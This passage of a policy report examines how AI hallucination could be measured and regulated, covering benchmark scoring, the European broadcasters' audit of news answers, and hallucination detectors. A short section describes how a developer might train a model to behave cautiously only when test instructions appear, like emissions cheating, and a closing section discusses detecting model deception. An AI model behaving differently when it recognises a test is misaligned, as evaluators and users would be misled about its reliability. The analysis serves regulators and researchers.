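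No technical argument can settle what t should be. Someone trying to remember an actor's name may be happy with an answer that is 60% likely to be right. A nurse checking a dose may want 99%, which implies a penalty of 99 points. Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm an error does, but that harm depends on the question, the product and the user. A single legal threshold for general-purpose models would therefore be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

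Artificial Analysis itself uses two different trade-offs between accuracy and hallucination. Its index of general ability doesn't use the net score, but gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, a weight of 5%. Fable 5.2 would earn about 10 of these 15 points and Carbon between 9 and 11, so Carbon might come out ahead despite its lower net score.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how confident a model should be before it answers. Without a stated threshold, developers have to guess which one the examiner wants, and no model can be best for every purpose unless it is always right. The instructions for AA-Omniscience make clear that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not how much better. A regulator could run the test with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% and publish all the results. A hospital could then look at the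 results for 90%, and the maker of a quiz app at those for 50%. This would suit a disclosure rule better than a performance standard, because buyers would choose the threshold.

### Leaks, tuning and a moving pass mark

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The update dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors. Most models score lower on the new version, although the models haven't changed. If a statute had required a fixed net score, some products that had been legal might have become illegal when the test changed. Keeping the old test would have avoided this, but that test would soon have stopped distinguishing between good models. An agency running such a test would need the power to adjust the pass mark with each version.

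Artificial Analysis first published a sample of 600 questions and invited AI developers to use it to make their models more reliable. It withheld the other 90% because developers who trained on them could quickly make the test useless. Version 1.1 leaves out those 600 questions and has a new public sample.

At the launch of version 1.1, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average. Developers had probably had little time to train on the new public questions, so the close match mainly shows that those questions are a fair sample. Comparing the two scores is also an easy way to catch cheating later, because a model trained on the public questions should score higher on them than on the private ones.

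That check depends on the private questions staying secret. To test a model that runs only on its maker's servers, an examiner has to send the questions there, and the company could keep them.

A company might be able to game the test without the questions, because Jackson and colleagues printed the full instructions that accompany each one. A developer could train a model to be cautious when those instructions appear and to guess freely otherwise, much as some carmakers programmed engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. This is only a possibility, but legal penalties would make cheating more tempting. An examiner could reduce the risk by varying the instructions and keeping them secret.

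Even if nobody cheats, the test may not reflect how models behave in everyday use. Few people tell a chatbot that they would rather have no answer than a wrong one, and without that instruction, a model may guess even if it would otherwise say it doesn't know.

The marking may not be independent, because one provider's model marks its rivals' answers. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the original test because it agreed with human markers more often than the three alternatives the team tried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna marks version 1.1. An answer that is a date or a number leaves little room for favouritism, but companies that failed a legal test would complain. For a different test, of longer pieces of work, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three providers to reduce this bias.

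A change of marker can also affect the results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer marking model for some of the checks behind its general index in August, most models moved by less than a point, but one gained 2.7. A gain that size would matter to a company whose model was just below the pass mark. Artificial Analysis also works with some of the firms it ranks, and it launched a test of visual documents with Google DeepMind in November 2026. Such ties may be fine for a private publisher, but an official examiner would need stricter rules.

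### Other tests, other winners

A model's rank on AA-Omniscience depends partly on the subject. In the original results, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 did best in business; and Grok 4 did best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries such as the United States and Britain, so a French hospital or a Kenyan law firm could easily get different results.

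Results can differ even more between tests that measure different things. Vectara, a software company, ranks models by how often they add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. This measures faithfulness to the document, whereas AA-Omniscience measures recall. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reported that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked second on Vectara's leaderboard in October 2025, with a rate of 0.7%. A month later, Jackson and colleagues cited its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a model that can recall many facts but guesses so often that its answers are unreliable.

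These are different versions, so the comparison is not exact. But the two results are compatible, because a model can copy accurately from a document it is given and still make things up when it has none. A company free to choose its own test would naturally advertise the 0.7%.

SimpleQA Verified, much like AA-Omniscience, consists of short questions that a model answers from memory. Google's FACTS suite combines recall with search, images and supplied documents, and HalluHard tests longer answers over several turns of conversation. Results would be hard to compare if the law let each provider pick a test, but requiring a single test would lead providers to concentrate on the skill it measured. Requiring a few quite different tests, such as one of recall and one of summarising, would reduce both problems at some extra cost.

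### Asking the same question in different ways

Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models, and the net scores hardly changed. They concluded that one run per model is enough. That is reasonable for estimating an average score, but a model's individual answers can change between runs even when its average stays steady.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested for this in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions from eight existing tests, then repeated the questions with changes that should have made no difference. Depending on the test, they shuffled the answer options, shuffled the worked examples that came before the question, or had a program paraphrase the text. They measured the share of questions on which a model's answer differed between at least two versions. They call the general problem "prompt multiplicity".

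Llama2-13B-Chat, an older model from Meta, got about 35% of the questions right on a medical test called Med-HALT. Its accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between versions of the test, but on about 60% of the questions, its answer depended on the version. Another Meta model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, was almost exactly as accurate, so a ranking by accuracy would have treated the two as equals, but it changed its answer on only 31% of the questions.

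The pattern was different on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The largest model from each family changed its answer on only 17% to 23% of the questions, and most of the errors were the same across versions, apparently because the models had learned the misconceptions.

Ganesh and colleagues argue that the two kinds of error do different harm. One of their examples is a question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. The basic version of Llama3-8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options, so a doctor who asked twice might notice something was wrong. Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. Asking again would only have made the doctor more confident. Consistent errors are also the most likely to add up across society.

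They suggest counting an answer as reliable only if it is both right and consistent, meaning that the answers to two randomly chosen versions of the question agree at least 80% of the time. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, accuracy was typically 25% to 30%, but only 15% to 20% of answers met this stricter standard. Giving models documents to consult made them more accurate overall, but it also introduced a new source of inconsistency because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents.

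The models in this study were small and are now several generations old, and they chose from a list instead of writing their own answers. The researchers didn't check that the paraphrases kept their meaning. Current models are probably much more consistent, but they are not perfect. Google DeepMind's new test, Humanity's First Exam, measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4% and was not one of Google's, even though Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

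A common test could also measure consistency by asking each question in, say, five ways and reporting how often a model answered all five correctly. This would cost about five times as much to run. With short questions and automatic marking, that seems affordable for a large provider, though the expense might matter more to a small one.

### Steps towards a common method

NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI, AI 600-1, defines hallucination broadly and calls it "confabulation." The term covers confident false statements, answers that depart from what the user supplied, and answers that contradict the model's earlier statements. AA-Omniscience measures only the first of these.

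In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance, AI 800-2, for comment. The draft covers choosing a test that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and meant for developers, deployers and outside testers. Such guidance could make results easier to check and repeat, but two companies could follow it carefully and still choose different tests.

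Any common method would have to specify how long a model may reason. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, describes a study by researchers at Google and the Technion, an Israeli university, which found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but failed to recall about a third of them without extra reasoning. With more time to reason, the models recovered up to 65% of the facts they had missed. The effect is smaller among the top settings on AA-Omniscience, where Fable 5.2 scores 79%, 78% and 77% at its best three. Still, a company could submit its most expensive setting for testing and give most customers a cheaper one, so the rules should require results for the settings people use.

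A second document, AI 800-3, deals with statistics. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced it in February 2026, separates two common meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions that the test is meant to represent. A regulator would normally care about generalized accuracy, which is less certain because a different selection of questions would have given a somewhat different result. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test without showing a clear difference in generalized accuracy.

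For a model that gets 79% of 3,000 questions right, the usual 95% margin of error for generalized accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell Fable 5.2 from Carbon, but if the pass mark were 78%, whether a model close to it passed would depend partly on chance. The test has only about 71 questions on each of its 42 topics, so the margin for a single topic grows to nine or ten points. A law that set separate standards for topics such as taxation and public policy would need a far bigger test.

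NIST also recommends a type of statistical model that can separate two reasons for an imperfect score. An AI model may reliably get some questions right and others wrong, or it may answer the same question differently on different attempts. In NIST's data, a group of AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but they answered each table question more consistently than each logic question. Detecting this difference requires asking each question several times, but Artificial Analysis asks each AA-Omniscience question only once.

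## The European broadcasters' audit of AI news answers

AA-Omniscience tests the knowledge stored in a model, but people also ask chatbots about recent events, which a chatbot has to look up. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC checked how well four companies' products answer such questions. Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a useful template for outside monitoring because the broadcasters used the free public versions and needed no help from the companies.

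### How the broadcasters ran it

Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Each asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service, the same 30 questions. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters collected 2,709 answers that they could grade, plus 353 answers to extra questions about local and national news.

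A total of 271 journalists from the same broadcasters graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They judged whether the facts and quotations were accurate, whether the cited sources supported the claims, and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. They also checked whether the answer wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster and whether it gave a non-expert enough context. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Each broadcaster's project team then rechecked every problem rated significant.

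| Answers with a significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Accuracy, leaving out quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |

Gemini did worst overall, although it had the fewest answers with serious factual errors. It misquoted people more often than the others, and when errors in quotations are counted, all four assistants had serious inaccuracies in 18% to 22% of answers. The margin of error on each figure is about three points, so the audit cannot show which assistant was the most accurate. A rule that scored companies on "any significant problem" would have penalized Gemini mostly for how it cited its sources.

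Many of the errors came from old information. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April. It told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006. Gemini told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space and suggested that the user was thinking of a film.

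The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, so they rarely admitted that they didn't know. How often they went wrong depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different mix of questions could easily have changed the headline figure by ten percentage points.

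### How far to trust the 45%

The broadcasters had a stake in the result. They compete with AI assistants for audiences, and one of them, CBC/Radio-Canada, was suing OpenAI over copyright. Hiding the assistants' names keeps graders from favouring one company, but they could still grade all the assistants harshly.

The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. With about 120 answers per broadcaster, chance alone would usually produce figures between about 36% and 54%. Either the assistants were worse in some languages or some journalists graded more strictly. We can't tell which from the audit because each broadcaster graded its own answers. Having two broadcasters grade some of the same answers would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

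The wording of the questions probably made the sourcing figures worse. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini often wrote "according to" the broadcaster but gave no link, or linked to another source. This happened in 54% of its answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU suspects that the instruction prompted this, and few ordinary users would type such an instruction. But many broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their websites lifted those blocks for the test, so the assistants may have had better sources than usual.

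The audit's biggest gap is that nobody graded search results or newspaper articles by the same criteria, and the EBU accepts that all news organisations make occasional errors of this kind. NPR, an American network and one of the 22 broadcasters, later ran a test that did include a comparison. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, to put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse, according to *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026). It is some reassurance about bias that a broadcaster published a result so favourable to chatbots.

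An error in an answer also doesn't show that the user is worse informed than they would have been otherwise. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people learned about as much about politics from chatbots as from searching the internet themselves. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots are steadily degrading public knowledge, at least in politics. The finding is compatible with the EBU's figures, since people can learn a lot from a source that is sometimes badly wrong.

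### Has it improved?

The BBC had run a smaller audit in December 2024, in which 45 journalists graded answers to 100 questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. In the BBC's own samples, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that round to 37% in 2025. That fall is too large to be chance, and it came even though the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones. But the second set of questions was fixed further in advance, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories. The share with serious inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, given samples of 362 and 237 answers.

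The EBU has apparently not repeated its audit. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The audit tested versions of the assistants that have long since been replaced, with ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash.

Other groups have run newer audits with different methods. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six models 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). They also wrote versions of some questions with a subtle false premise, to see whether the models would accept it. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes an audit of more than 12,500 answers from four chatbots, and Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026)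 gives the audit's error rate for election questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tests whether chatbots repeat ten false claims circulating online at the time.

| Audit | Date | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | May–June 2025 | Any significant problem | 45% |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | Significant inaccuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | Repeating a false claim | Over 28% |
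| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Wrong multiple-choice answer | 4% to 31%, by model |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Wrong answer to a question with a false premise | 30% to 81%, by model |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg | Published May 2026 | Factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Error, bias or poor source in an answer about elections | 90% |

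These figures can't be combined into a trend, but they show how much a regulator could change the apparent size of the problem by choosing what to count. Forum AI's rate is 36% when only errors count and 90% when bias and poor sources count too.

NewsGuard has used much the same method for longer, and its results show another way such figures can mislead. NewsGuard (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so the share they answered without repeating the false claim rose from 51% to 65%. The chatbots gave more good answers as well as more bad ones because they answered more questions.

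It would help to know whether similar rates hold in law and medicine, where errors can do more harm. The British evidence is worrying but offers no comparable figure, so it would not justify applying the EBU's 45% to a chatbot used by a hospital. When the consumer group Which? tested AI tools, Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund for a delayed or cancelled flight. In a September 2025 Which? survey, about one in five people said they always or often relied on AI for medical matters. The Open Data Institute, a research body, tested models on questions about UK public services and found that quality varied widely, with a long tail of bad answers.

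### What a test of memory misses

Suzgun and colleagues' results show why it matters to test the whole product. The models they compared got 89% to 97% of questions right with web search on, but only 51% to 61% with it off. More than 70% of all errors arose because a model found nothing relevant or relied on an article that gave different details, and a test without search would miss nearly all such errors. When a model found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer.

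It would also miss differences between languages. Average accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% for the other five regional services, even though the models read Hindi well. For questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

But an audit of this kind can penalise a company for obeying publishers' rules. The BBC forbids AI companies to copy its site without permission. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The summary suggests that Grok may have read the site more aggressively. A legal standard that rewarded accuracy on BBC stories would therefore favour companies that ignored publishers' wishes. An auditor could reduce the problem by drawing questions from stories that many outlets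 had covered.

An audit of products also does not show who is responsible for an error. The EBU could name the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, but for Copilot and Perplexity it could list only the default setting. A wrong answer might come from the model, from the search system around it or from a publisher blocking access to its content. If the law covered only providers of models, a regulator would need further tests to distinguish these causes.

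Leaks matter much less in a live audit than in a test with a fixed set of questions, because nobody can train a model in advance on questions about tomorrow's news.

They can also detect harm to third parties, which a recall test does not measure. For example, a broadcaster can lose credibility over a quotation it never published. In a BBC survey, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

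### The price of doing it continuously

Journalists told the EBU that checking a single answer could take several hours. If the average was between one and three hours, grading all 3,062 answers took roughly 3,000 to 9,000 hours. At €50 an hour, that is about €150,000 to €460,000 per round, excluding translation and management. Monthly rounds would cost about €2 million to €5.5 million a year. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a charity or a small broadcaster could not.

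Automated testing is far cheaper. Suzgun and colleagues used a program to write 150 questions a day, ask six models to answer them and score the results. But the questions were multiple choice, which overstates the models' accuracy. When the researchers removed the options and had other AI models grade the answers, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the responses by hand. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehood behind the most sensitive questions. But some chatbots gave outdated figures or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Asking every day also showed when a chatbot changed its answer, which a single round would have missed.

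A sensible programme might run automated tests daily and have people grade 600 answers each quarter. On the same assumptions, each round of grading would cost €30,000 to €90,000. With 150 answers per assistant, the margin of error on a 20% error rate would be about six percentage points. That is precise enough to spot a product much worse than its rivals, but too imprecise for a legal limit.

### What the broadcasters asked for

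The EBU and the BBC asked AI companies to publish their results regularly for each language and market. If the law required this, it would be a disclosure rule. They said they would prefer the industry to lead, but they wanted regulators to consider urgently how to improve the news in AI answers. In its press release, the EBU (2025) added that its members were urging national and European regulators to apply existing laws on digital services, media pluralism and the integrity of information. The EBU also called for continuing independent monitoring and was looking for ways to continue the research.

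Some of the requests serve the broadcasters more directly. They want more control over how AI companies use their work, and they want regulators to consider how prominently public broadcasters appear in AI answers. There may be good reasons for both, but a duty of accuracy would not require either, because an answer can be accurate without citing a public broadcaster.

The EBU's report includes no replies from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Perplexity. An official audit should show companies the graded answers and let them contest the ratings, especially on matters of judgment such as whether an answer to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" gives enough context. According to Full Fact, the chief executive of Microsoft AI has since told the BBC there is broad agreement that AI companies should accept independent auditors with access to their systems. He was talking about safety checks, and an audit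 of news answers would not even need that access.

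## Detectors that flag false statements in use

The EBU's audit graded about 3,000 finished answers. A detector could check each statement as a model writes it, and a law could require every provider to run one. Providers could already meet a rule that required only a working detector, since several methods exist and some need only the model's text. But no published results on paragraph-length answers would satisfy a rule that required detectors to catch most false statements without flagging many true ones.

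### Asking the same question ten times

A model that is guessing tends to guess differently each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. When they asked a model what the drug targets, it sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Their method has three steps:

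1. Ask the model the same question several times, typically ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how spread out the answers are.

In the simplest version, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If seven name G12C and three name G12D, it is about 0.9, and if all ten differ, it is 3.3. The detector flags any answer above a chosen threshold. This version needs only the model's text, so a deployer or an outside auditor could run it.

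Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and datasets. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Later results have been weaker. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, and semantic entropy averaged 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering, depending on the model. That study used newer models and five samples instead of ten, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a regulator shouldn't assume that a detector will match its published score when used on another product.

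The method also takes a lot of computation, because every check requires several extra answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) cut the number of samples needed by 41% on average. Long answers take more computation, since a program has to split them into claims, write questions about each claim and sample new answers to every question. A single paragraph can easily need dozens of extra answers.

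The method can also group answers incorrectly. When a model gave a television service's launch date sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply.

### Reading the model's internal activations

As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to estimate whether a statement is false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built one as follows:

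1. They had several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, write long answers full of names, dates and citations.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each of these items as supported or not.
3. They trained a probe to predict the labels from the activations.

The basic probe is a single formula:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the text, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The probe runs while the model writes and adds almost no computation. However, it needs access to the model's internals, so usually only the provider can run it on a closed model.

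On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the basic probe scored 0.87, a version that also slightly adjusted the model scored 0.90, and semantic entropy scored 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported items, the better probe caught 72% of unsupported ones. On short trivia questions, it caught 95%.

The probe is designed to detect invented items, so it can miss a false connection between real ones, such as a real judgment credited to a real judge who didn't write it. Obeso and colleagues say the probe isn't reliable enough for production. When they used probes to stop doubtful answers, reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, similar to the 52% loss in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

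Detecting an error also doesn't fix it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that altering the activations in which probes could detect errors did not correct them. The provider would still have to withhold the answer, add a warning or look the fact up.

### Errors that never vary

Both methods have more trouble with errors that a model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all agree with the original wrong answer. They tested detectors on four models and two sets of science and trivia questions, separating these errors from the rest:

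| AUROC, range across models and datasets | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

Semantic entropy does no better than chance at detecting self-consistent errors, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, as do ten identical right ones.

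Self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer each time, may also become a larger share of all errors. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The largest model compared had 72 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for today's leading models. If it does, semantic entropy will detect a shrinking share of errors, and it will miss the ones that Ganesh and colleagues expected to mislead a user who asks twice.

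A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A provider could therefore run another company's open-weight model on its own servers as a checker, though it would have to pass every answer through that second model.

### Checking claims against the web

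The third method checks the answer against outside evidence. A program splits the answer into separate claims, searches for each one, and asks a language model whether the pages support it, contradict it or do neither. This needs only the answer's text and a search engine, so almost anyone can do it, and it can catch an error that a model always repeats. It will fail when the web repeats the same mistake. Alansari and Luqman add that incomplete or outdated pages can make a checker miss false statements and flag true ones.

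*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as fact-checkers on 1,913 claims from older models' answers to questions about misinformation on Japanese social media. When given the page that human annotators had relied on, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the right verdict on 74% of claims and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 75%. On the claims that directly answered the user's question, which matter most, GPT-5.1 was right on 71% and Sonnet 5 on 67%.

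People also struggled. Three professional annotators could not settle 29% of the claims from the pages available to them, usually nine or ten. A rule that required a verdict on every claim would therefore force a checker to guess.

Human checking cost about $7.50 per claim. At 11 claims per answer, checking one answer would cost more than $80. Checking with software is far cheaper but still costs much more than writing the text. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard AI-written misinformation is to verify, estimated that a cheap model could write an article for about a tenth of a cent, while checking it cost over 20 cents. On average, search fees made up roughly two-thirds of the checking cost. At 20 cents each, checking a million answers would cost $200,000, so a provider with hundreds of millions of users could afford to check a sample but probably not every answer.

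### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 80% of false statements and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. That is slightly better than the best probe did on long answers. How far users can trust its flags depends on how many statements are false to begin with:

| Per 10,000 statements | 2% are false | 20% are false |
|---|---|---|
| False statements flagged | 160 | 1,600 |
| True statements flagged | 980 | 800 |
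| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 67% |
| Share of unflagged statements that are false | 0.5% | 5% |

When 2% of statements are false, six out of seven flags are false alarms. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1.6% of true statements. Unless the detector also improves, the share of flags that are false alarms rises as models make fewer errors.

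Longer answers are more likely to trigger false alarms. If an answer contains 11 true claims and the detector's mistakes are independent, there is a 69% chance that it flags at least one. Users would probably learn to ignore the warnings. The detector still helps, since only 0.5% of the statements it leaves unflagged are false, compared with 2% of all statements. But a provider that withheld every flagged statement would lose a tenth of its true ones.

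Academic conferences already face this problem with invented references. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on 2,526 real and fake references. Individual checkers wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of the real ones. If 2% of references are fake, which the researchers consider realistic, only about 16% of flags from the best independent checker, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be right. It also missed about half of the fakes.

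Giving a checker access to databases can increase false alarms. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 13% of real references from memory and 43% when it could look them up, because it tended to treat a reference missing from one database as invented. Kim and colleagues got much better results by running their own rule-based tool first and sending only the uncertain cases to a language model. This method caught 99% of fakes and wrongly flagged 4% of real references. If 2% of references were fake, about a third of its flags would be correct. But they developed the tool alongside the test, and they treat the result as an upper bound.

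A detector too unreliable to judge individual statements could still help estimate a provider's overall error rate. The detector in the example flags a share of statements equal to 10% plus 0.7 times the share that are false, so if it flags 11.4%, the error rate is 2%. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. If the detector flags 11% of true statements instead of the assumed 10%, the same calculation gives an error rate of 3.4% when the true rate is 2%.

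False-alarm rates can also change without notice. Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 through an online service in May and September 2026, and the share of real references it wrongly flagged rose from 7% to 15%. An official certificate issued in May would have been out of date by September, so a regulator would need to retest detectors regularly or require companies to use a fixed version.

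### Who checks the checkers?

To certify a detector, an examiner needs answers already labelled true or false. Labelling by people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They collected three small models' answers to the same 300 questions, had people label all 900 answers, and compared those labels with the verdicts of seven AI judges.

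The result depended heavily on the judge's instructions. In one version, the judge had to mark an answer as hallucinated if it went beyond the reference answer, and in another, only if it contained something false. If the reference answer is "Riyadh" and a model replies "Riyadh, which lies inland", a judge following the first version would mark the reply as hallucinated even though it is true.

| 900 answers | Called hallucinated | True answers wrongly flagged | False answers missed |
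|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4, told to follow the reference | 86% | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, told to look for falsehoods | 48% | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to follow the reference | 49% | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to look for falsehoods | 44% | 54 | 58 |

When GPT-5.4 judged the same answers with different instructions, the share it flagged as hallucinated fell by nearly half. The change had little effect on the share Claude flagged. Even with the better instructions, each model disagreed with the human labels on about one answer in eight. Two people agreed with each other more closely than any model judge agreed with them, but one person supplied the main labels for all 900 answers.

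Valjakka and colleagues point out that many detector studies, including most of the original tests of semantic entropy, relied on labels made by comparing answers with a reference. The scores published in those studies may therefore partly measure how well a detector predicts extra detail. The probe study by Obeso and colleagues also had labelling problems. When the team planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, its automatic labeller caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

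A judge should also detect how wrong an answer is. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (September 2026), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues took correct answers to 100 questions and produced five versions of each, from an accurate paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. In one answer about American independence, they changed the month from July to August, then the year, and finally the country from which the thirteen colonies won independence, replacing Britain with Spain.

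They then compared two ways of scoring the answers against the reference. Six models that gave a direct overall verdict produced scores with correlations of −0.62 to −0.74 with the amount of error, where −1 would be perfect. For methods that split each answer into claims and checked them separately, the correlations were −0.82 to −0.87. One of the worst judges was a model trained specifically to grade other models. The 2025 experiments used small, older models as judges, so current models may well have closed the gap. Both approaches were also given the correct answer, which a detector in everyday use does not have.

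Judges also differ in strictness. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast tended to accept unsupported claims. A company that could choose its own judge would have a reason to prefer a lenient one. An official test would need to specify the judge and its instructions, and check both against human labels that providers have not seen.

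### A false statement is not always a lie

A regulator cannot use these methods to determine whether a model is deceiving anyone. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish arbitrary errors from "lies" told in pursuit of a reward, and they designed semantic entropy to detect only arbitrary errors. If a model has learned that Riyadh is the capital of Saudi Arabia but writes "Jeddah" in every version of an advertisement, the entropy is zero and the method does not flag the false statement. Checking the claim against the web would catch the falsehood but would not show that the model had learned the correct answer.

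Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper, one of the first to use probes to look for lies inside a model, said in its title that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". According to *Detection Without Correction*, their probe learned to tell true statements from false ones, which is a different task because an honest mistake and a lie would have the same label. To detect deception, an examiner also needs evidence of what the model believes, such as its answers to the neutral questions in the MASK test.

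This hardly matters for a rule about reliability, since a wrong dose is just as dangerous whether or not the model had learned the right one.

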